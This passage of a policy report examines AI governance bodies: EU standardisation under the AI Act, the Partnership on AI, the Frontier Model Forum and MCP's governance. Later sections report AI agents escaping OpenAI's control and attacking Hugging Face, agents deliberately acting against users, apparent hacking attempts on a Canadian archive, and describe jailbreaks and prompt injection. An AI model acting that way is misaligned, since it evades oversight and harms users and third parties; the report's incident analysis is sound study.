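Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one identified representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. The count is stronger evidence that industry had a majority than that American technology giants dominated.

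Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The Commission had told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was exactly 200, companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% of the experts, if none of the 57 missing from the list belonged to that group, to 68%, if all of them did. The committee also grew, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts attended its May 2025 meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely to list themselves online, but consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, so they may be overrepresented in the list.

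In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and defended this as useful for highly technical work. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to a survey begun in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot check the survey because the results are on an internal platform. The disagreement may largely be about how to classify consultants. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted all 24 consultants as independents, companies would have made up 38% of its total and everyone else 62%. Consultants don't have to say who pays them, so neither classification is reliable.

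In response to the criticism, CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had made unusual efforts to inform the public, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They also stressed that the public enquiry is open to all interested parties. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the count, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

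### The global committee and ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 can build on existing international work. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have a joint committee on AI called SC 42, in which national delegations have equal votes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards (2024)* describes SC 42 as the most active international body in the field, but slow, and notes that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall.

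CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritise international standards that meet European needs, and JTC 21 must consider adopting those of SC 42. By June 2025 CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for JTC 21. A company that helps write an international standard can therefore shape the European one before work on it begins. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards on JTC 21's list, and six of those editors worked for companies.

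The main conflict concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage their use of AI. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American interests and large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard under Article 17. Companies operating in many countries would then have needed only one system. Other experts objected that the standard covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

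They also objected to the concept of risk in ISO/IEC 42001. If a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects qualified older applicants, the maker considers the effect on its own objectives under the standard, such as the danger of lawsuits or lost customers, and can weigh that danger against profit. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the company nothing.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line, keep what it could and depart from it elsewhere. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, but the companies that wanted the international text failed to get it adopted as it stood. This is evidence that industry had not fully captured JTC 21, though the outcome owed much to the Commission, because no standard could give the companies the presumption of conformity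 they wanted without its approval.

### Missed deadlines and a disputed shortcut

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk duties were to apply. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. A later presentation to the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. On that schedule, companies might have had to comply with the law before they had any standard to follow.

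In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, told JTC 21 to postpone new projects that the Commission had not requested. Then, in mid-October, they adopted two more controversial measures. Small groups of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft approved in the public enquiry vote could skip the formal vote.

Leaders of several of the standards projects argued in a letter that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the basic principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The American Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* warned that bypassing consensus was testing confidence abroad in European standards,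 and reported that the group leading global work on AI standards had paused in response.

CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the working groups would still see each draft for "information and final comments", and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. National bodies would still vote once, so some safeguards remained. But a working group that can only comment no longer controls its text. If a standard skipped the formal vote, the committee would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. A fault reported during the enquiry could therefore gain legal effect and remain in the standard until it was revised.

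The committee's chair then prepared a plan to address the experts' concerns. ETUC's newsletter for November 2025 shows uneven progress. The working group on quality management had agreed its draft unanimously on 14 October, and the public enquiry was open until 22 January 2026. The cybersecurity draft was nearly ready for its own enquiry. The groups on data quality and on bias still hoped to produce working drafts in December.

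The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, was the first to complete the process. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that makers of high-risk systems who follow the standard will be presumed to conform with Article 17. The presumption doesn't extend to the Act's other requirements. The documents that CEN and CENELEC had earlier adopted from ISO and IEC can help companies organise their work but don't provide this legal protection.

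By then the law had changed. In 2026 legislators adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates. Duties for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, credit and policing will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

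### Why the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC mainly blame the novelty of the task. In their presentation to the Council, they said that the standards were the first of their kind and that many experts had never drafted a standard. The faults the Commission found in February 2025 are consistent with that explanation, because inexperienced authors often struggle with scope and detail. The experts also spent the first fifteen months working on standards for a law that legislators had not finished, and the Commission replaced its request in 2025 to match the final Act.

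Earlier harmonised standards dealt with health and safety, but those for the AI Act also had to protect fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. Laboratories can test how easily a toy catches fire, and experts broadly agree on what a good result is, but there is much less agreement on what makes a hiring tool fair.

The procedure also slows the work, since it involves national positions, a public enquiry and repeated rounds of comments. The standards were late partly because the deadline was optimistic. The Commission allowed about 27 months, and the first standard took 41. The IETF often takes about as long, even without national delegations or formal votes.

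Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work in SC 42. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that company interests caused delay, but not that anyone intended it, because a company may argue for one global standard simply because it wants one.

The order in which the drafts advanced suggests that novelty and subject matter delayed the standards more than company obstruction did. The quality management draft finished first, despite the best-documented dispute between companies and their critics, and standards bodies have decades of experience in that field. The drafts on bias and data quality, which are harder to measure and more closely tied to fundamental rights, were far behind. The effects of novelty and subject matter are hard to separate because the newest topics were also the most political.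 Companies may also have resisted the bias standard in ways that never became public.

Whatever caused it, the delay helped companies that would rather not have the rules. Mondaq's article on classifying high-risk systems says that missing standards and guidance had made the August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses. The Act's duties didn't depend on the standards, so legislators could have kept the date and let companies find their own ways to comply. Instead they postponed the duties, and job applicants and borrowers will wait sixteen months longer for protection. Companies whose staff sit on future committees may conclude that slow drafting can delay a law. Small firms also gained time, but they had to plan for longer without knowing what the rules would require.

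### What grants can and cannot buy

EU law gives small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to take part in European standardisation. Each group has a recognised organisation that receives EU money and can join the discussions but not vote. On average, the Commission gives €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the workers' body ETUC. These sums total about €4.2 million a year and cover the organisations' work on standards for every kind of product.

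Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that combining her members' views while attending the meetings was a full-time job. Another non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the documents. Small firms have similar problems, since a company with a dozen employees can't easily spare one for years of meetings. The recognised organisations also have no automatic place at ISO and IEC, where many of the texts begin. Joining those discussions would require twice the resources.

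The money has nevertheless given these organisations real positions on JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which produced the only draft to win unanimous agreement by November 2025. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. Since 2023, ETUC has led the then-new task group on inclusiveness, which ran the survey of the committee's membership. Environmental representatives have mostly followed the work. Other civil society organisations take part, including the children's rights group 5Rights.

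Civil society participants said they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. They are probably right that a good argument can change a text in a working group, but the drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare successive versions to check the participants' own assessment. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the effect would become clear only after the votes.

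The shortcuts of October 2025 threatened these organisations more than they threatened large companies. The organisations have no vote, so they can influence a standard only by arguing in the working group and commenting on drafts, and the new measures weakened both. A multinational with staff on several mirror committees could still influence how countries voted. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the recognised organisations before deciding.

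### Two court cases and an unfinished inquiry

The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal, because such a standard forms part of EU law. The case began as a building dispute in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had sued Irish Asphalt, which supplied the crushed stone for a youth centre that later cracked. Their contract referred to a standard based on a European one, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the European standard. The ruling relied partly on the Commission's control over the standard-setting process, including its duty to check the final text.

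If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them without paying. Two non-profits, the American Public.Resource.Org and Ireland's Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed both decisions because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted. The ruling still threatens standards bodies that depend on sales, and they could come to rely more on membership fees, which large companies can afford more easily.

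The judgment covers finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the public should also be able to see who wrote them and what happened at the meetings. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It also proposed conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

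The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect and so is not yet part of EU law, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that the rules for expert groups would exclude people who work for AI companies, and that the committee needs their expertise. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but a poor reason not to disclose them. The Commission added that the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission is supposed to monitor whether the process is balanced, yet it has no official record of who employs the participants.

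In April 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in a letter that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and participant lists. In November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies.

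### May a committee decide how much bias is acceptable?

Even a fully transparent committee might be the wrong body to make some of these decisions. The Act requires the risks remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not define the word. A standard on bias raises the same difficulty, because someone has to choose what to measure.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the employer's criteria. A perfectly accurate hiring tool would select 60% of the men and 40% of the women. It would pass a test that compares error rates, since it makes no mistakes about either group, but fail a test that demands equal selection rates. To select 50 of each, it would have to reject ten men who met the criteria and accept ten women who did not. That might be justified if the criteria themselves reflected past discrimination. Statistics cannot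 settle which test is right, so a committee that makes one of them compulsory has made a political choice.

The committee can avoid the choice by writing a standard about process, which might require the company to measure bias, explain its method and record what it did. Hallensleben said that standards bodies tend to work this way, and that this makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. A process standard also leaves the value judgement to the company. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system.

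Giorgi accepts that laws would become too complicated if legislators wrote all the technical details, but she thinks they should not leave decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations. EU case law gives this view some support. In the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice held that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion over policy. Lawyers disagree about whether this limit applies to standards, which remain voluntary and need the Commission's approval.

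The Commission argues that legislators have already set the essential requirements and that it will check every standard against them. This check works well when a requirement is specific, but a requirement of "acceptable" risk gives the Commission very little to check against. The Commission also says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text matches the law. Input legitimacy is weakest for decisions about what risk is acceptable, since neither voters nor most of the people affected have a representative with a vote.

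### The power to write common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write its own *common specifications* if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do not adequately protect fundamental rights. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would by following a standard, while any other company must show that its own solution is at least as good. Representatives of the member states vote on the specifications before the Commission can adopt them, so elected governments have more control over them than over a standard.

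JTC 21 missed its deadline in 2025, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission had reasons to be patient, because writing specifications itself would require the same scarce experts, many of whom work for companies, and the result might suit those companies' products less well. Its officials would also have to decide for themselves how much bias is acceptable.

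The threat of using the power could still have helped JTC 21's members agree. ICANN's temporary privacy rules of 2018 gave its community a reason to agree on a replacement. JTC 21's members faced no such pressure, because the Commission had said it was not preparing an alternative to their standards and legislators were postponing the date when companies would need them.

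## The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies also agree on safe practice in forums whose documents lack the legal effect of a European standard. The two best known are the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. The Partnership, founded in 2016, includes charities, universities and campaign groups as well as companies, while the Forum, founded in 2023, admits only frontier developers. Neither can force its members to do anything, so the value of each depends on whether membership changes how they behave.

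### The Partnership on AI and its critics

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the founders of the Partnership, a charity funded by companies and foundations. The founders promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to abangtechco's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). This mix gives the Partnership a fair claim to input legitimacy, although its civil society members represent causes rather than an electorate.

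The Partnership mainly publishes research and recommended practices, and it has taken firmer positions on products that its largest members did not sell. In 2019 it warned that the risk-scoring software used in American courts was unfit for deciding which defendants to detain. None of the founding companies was a major seller of that software. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, and the Partnership's 2020 guide to the technology explained how it works without taking a position on whether to ban it.

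Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020 after a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had joined to influence corporate behaviour, but did not find that the Partnership had changed companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. Members' views differed so widely that the documents they could agree on were of little use to Access Now. Governments were becoming more open to bans, so it decided to put its effort elsewhere.

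The complaint about corporate behaviour is more damaging. A forum that includes sellers of facial recognition was never likely to endorse a ban, but it could reasonably have got them to consult its other members regularly. Access Now was only one of more than 100 members and gave no examples in its letter, but events that summer support its view. In June 2020, the protests over the police killing of George Floyd led three of the Partnership's founders to restrict their facial recognition businesses within weeks. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell it to American police for the time being. The EU later banned most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes.

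The Partnership has asked more of companies since Access Now resigned, though the resignation may not be the reason. In 2023 it published a framework for synthetic media, such as AI-generated video. The framework's supporters, including OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok, agreed to provide case studies of how they applied it. Outsiders can compare these accounts with the companies' products, but a company that applies the framework badly still risks little more than embarrassment.

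### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its US tax category, 501(c)(6), covers business leagues, such as chambers of commerce, that promote their members' common interests. The law allows it to lobby, but it has a policy against doing so.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, explained the policy to a House subcommittee in June 2026 and promised not to advocate specific measures (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He then urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, and to clarify what companies may share under antitrust law. Both requests would suit the Forum's members, though neither was lobbying for a particular bill.

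An operating board with one representative from each member company oversees Meserole. Four of the six board members listed in the Frontier Model Forum's latest annual report had job titles in policy or external affairs, and none came from outside the companies. In their launch announcement, the founders promised that the Forum would set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from diverse backgrounds, to help guide its strategy. Neither the annual report nor the Forum's own summary of its governance mentions such a board. Outside biosafety experts have attended the Forum's working group meetings, but attending gives them no say over what it does.

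The Frontier Model Forum requires members to have frontier models, but firms well behind the leaders can qualify. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scored 60 on the relevant tests and the best new model scored 90, a company whose model scored 65 would meet the definition.

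The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the other conditions. A company must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Its safety reviews must be ones that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", so a company can meet this condition without ever having delayed a deployment.

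If member fees supplied all of the Forum's $3 million in revenue, each member would pay an average of $500,000. These companies can easily afford that, but they are the Forum's only regular source of money, and it would struggle to keep operating if several left at once.

### Grants and technical advice

The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund, is the Forum's most visible contribution to work outside the companies. The four founding members paid for it with the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. The non-profit Meridian Institute managed the fund until 2025, when the institute began to close down and the Forum took over. The fund therefore no longer has an intermediary between the companies and researchers who may produce unwelcome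 results about their models.

One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, many of them with photographs or microscope images. It measures how well a model could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, shares it with regulators, academic researchers and company safety teams. Regulators and academics can therefore use it to check a company's claims about its own model, which few of the Forum's other activities allow.

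By September 2026 the Forum had also published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The reports cover tests of dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risks. Members do not have to follow them. This advice could matter more if it is adopted into a formal standard. Meserole pointed Congress to a project on frontier AI risks at INCITS, an American standards body.

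### What rivals tell each other

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

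Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. It can send the prompt to OpenAI, whose engineers can test their own model and train it to refuse. OpenAI may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as evaluations and threat detection. Sharing is voluntary, so Anthropic may also keep the jailbreak to itself.

This exchange is the best argument for a closed forum. In its May 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum argued that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A company would be foolish to describe an unrepaired flaw to more than 100 organisations, and publishing it would help attackers. This kind of sharing also needs little enforcement, because the company that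 learns of a jailbreak benefits from fixing its own model, and the sender hopes to receive similar information later.

The cost of this privacy is that outsiders have to take most of the results on trust.

| Subject | What the Forum has published | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Names and titles of board members | Votes and minutes |
| Money | Total revenue and the safety fund's grants | Each member's fee |
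| Sharing | Categories of information and permitted uses | The full agreement, and how much each member has shared |
| Results | A general statement that sharing improved safety | Which safeguards changed as a result |

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" information, including collections of jailbreaks. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no numbers, although a count of shared jailbreaks, or the average time members took to fix them, would not help an attacker. The Forum also plans to let other frontier developers join a trial.

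Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) reports that members also began working together through the Forum in April to stop Chinese competitors from extracting their models' outputs. A competitor can train its own model on those outputs, a method called distillation. Meserole told Congress that a model copied in this way gains the original's capabilities but not its safeguards. That is a safety problem, but the copies also compete with the members' products, so this cooperation is weak evidence of what members would do when safety costs them money.

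### Did membership improve safety frameworks?

A safety framework is a developer's statement of which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The Forum claims a key role in pioneering these frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one before November 2024, when the Forum issued its first brief on the frameworks' components. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025.

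The Forum's advice may have helped the later three, but they also had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all six members and several other companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI made the same promise without belonging to the Forum, and it also published a draft that month. The promise therefore explains the timing better than Forum membership does.

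The Forum has a better claim to have influenced what the frameworks contain. In May 2025 it reported an emerging consensus among companies on a core threshold for biological risk. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds, based on whether a model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon. But Meta's top risk level applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so its model might not reach that level if a rival's already gave the same help. OpenAI compared its model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's recent release would not affect the assessment.

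The consequences of crossing a threshold also differed. OpenAI's "High" level required safeguards before release, and its "Critical" level required them during development as well. Meta promised to withhold a model at its second-highest level and to stop development at the highest. Each company ran its own tests and decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. After two years of shared advice, the companies had a common vocabulary, but they could still make different decisions based on the same test result.

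### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. A new version without this pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

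No forum could have stopped this change. The Partnership could have criticised it but had no authority over Anthropic's policy. The Frontier Model Forum could hardly criticise it, since its board consisted of Anthropic's head of global affairs and representatives of five rivals, several of which had similar escape clauses to defend. Anthropic probably still met the Forum's membership test after the revision, because its reviews could still delay a model.

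A closed industry body can put more pressure on its members than the Frontier Model Forum does. American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects their plants and keeps its ratings confidential, but the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, and a federal regulator can shut a plant down. The Forum has no inspectors, and its members face no comparable insurer or regulator.

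Anthropic's argument about pausing alone concerns a problem that a forum might be able to solve. Suppose two developers each value a joint pause at 3 and a joint race at 1, and a developer that pauses alone gets 0. The outcome depends on what a developer gets by racing while its rival pauses. If it gets 2, each will pause as long as it trusts the other to do so, and a forum that builds trust may be enough. If it gets 4, each will race even if it is sure the other will pause, and only a penalty of more than 1 for racing would change its decision. The Forum can build trust but cannot impose penalties. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may promise each other about holding back products.

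In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. Companies also continued to delay models without a forum's involvement. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

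### After the attack on Hugging Face

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguished sharing information from reporting incidents and responding to them. It described reporting as formally notifying a public authority, usually because the law requires it, and response as mainly the job of the developer concerned. It warned that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a duty to report.

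Aviation separates these tasks successfully. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. A separate federal agency investigates crashes and publishes its findings. The Forum's private channel somewhat resembles the NASA programme, but AI had no equivalent of the crash investigators when OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

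OpenAI organised the inquiry itself. According to Fortune (2026), it promised a review with external advisors, which its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and two independent research organisations published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of these organisations was METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm.

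The Frontier Model Forum had no visible part in this. Its list of publications on 10 September included nothing about the attack, and the brief it published on 31 July dealt with AI agents and biological tools. In early June, the Forum had issued advice on securing agents. Meserole summarised some of that advice for Congress, including the principle that an agent should be able to do only what its task requires. OpenAI was a member and had access to the advice, but its agents still got out the following month.

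Members may have discussed the attack privately, since their agreement covers dangerous forms of model autonomy and lets them use shared information to improve their incident plans, but the public learned nothing from any such discussion. Public disclosures across the industry were slow and often incomplete. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

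METR's work before the attack weakens the case for excluding outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all Forum members, had given METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information. METR's report on the risks, published in May 2026, included 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Rivals can therefore share information with an independent body that publishes its findings, if they trust it to protect sensitive details. Keeping information among members still makes sense for working jailbreaks, but it is harder to justify for accounts of what went wrong.

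METR depended on the companies' permission and wanted a more regular arrangement. After the attack, it proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and that they be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its president, Chris Painter, stressed to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

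An incident in Canada shows why access to company logs matters. Transluce, another research organisation, found evidence that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June. The attempts resembled activity that Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link those agents to the attempts. An investigator with access to OpenAI's logs might have quickly determined whether they were responsible.

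## The Agentic AI Foundation and MLCommons: standards set by adoption

Many AI agents now connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which spread before any committee had approved it. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Anthropic's main competitors adopted it within months. MCP had no formal rules for making changes until July 2025, and Anthropic handed it to a new consortium that December. This process avoided deadlock, but only the people who found the design useful had agreed to it.

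### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot open a calendar by itself. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to move a dentist's appointment:

1. The chatbot application connects to an MCP server, a small program that sits in front of the calendar.
2. The server sends a list of its tools, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs.
3. The application shows this list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the appointment and the new time.
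4. The application passes the request to the server, which changes the calendar and returns the result for the model to read.

With MCP as a shared format, ten applications and twenty services need 30 connectors, one for each application and service, instead of 200, one for each pairing. But because the model acts on text it reads, an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a tool description. This is called prompt injection.

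### Rivals adopt it

OpenAI had adopted MCP across its products by March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed soon after, according to Avaya, a maker of call-centre software. Avaya, which later joined the consortium, credits MCP with skipping the years of committee negotiation that standards usually need. ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026) reports that downloads of the main MCP software kits had reached almost 500 million a month by September 2026. This figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, which is better evidence of real use.

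The companies had little "vested interest" in the design, to use Farrell and Simcoe's term, which helps explain why they didn't fight over it. Anthropic doesn't charge for MCP. OpenAI and Google compete on their models rather than on connectors, so they gave up little by accepting a competitor's format. Anthropic also supplied working software from the start, the "running code" that IETF engineers value.

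In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic merged two competing designs for showing forms and charts inside a chat, one from OpenAI and one from independent developers, into an MCP extension. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) credits the merger to MCP's move to a neutral foundation. But Nalley chairs the foundation's board, and the two companies had already shared MCP for months before the move.

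### What a board seat costs

The new home is the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, while OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed other tools for agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports. Their influence depends largely on what they pay. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists these fees for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

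| Tier | Fee | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat and full voting rights |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free | No vote and no board seat |

Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold all eight Platinum places in the Agentic AI Foundation. In July 2026, seven of the eight people on its Governing Board worked for these companies, and the eighth, from Shopify, represented Gold members. The foundation would survive the loss of any one funder more easily than the Frontier Model Forum would, but a small firm cannot buy a guaranteed seat.

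The board sets the budget and strategy. A Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, reviews new projects, and anyone can watch its meetings. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an Anthropic employee chairs the committee and a Microsoft employee co-chairs it. Neither the board nor the committee normally decides what goes into MCP.

### Who decides what goes into MCP

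Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which needs a sponsor among the project's maintainers. Eight Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two of them are also Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and can appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers. The project's governance document describes the Lead Maintainer role as "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a title that open-source projects use half-jokingly.

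Both Leads work for Anthropic, so its employees still make the final decisions about MCP even though the company gave it away. David Soria Parra helped invent the protocol, and Den Delimarsky joined him as Lead in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project gives seats to individuals rather than companies, partly to "prevent capture by any single organization", according to its governance proposal. The rule lets maintainers keep their seats when they change jobs, but it doesn't stop one company from employing several of them. The IETF also treats participants as individuals, but it limits how many voting members of its nominating committee may share an employer. Only MCP's Leads may propose changes to the governance rules, so the other Core Maintainers cannot put a similar limit to a vote. The change would also need approval from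 two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from a Linux Foundation company.

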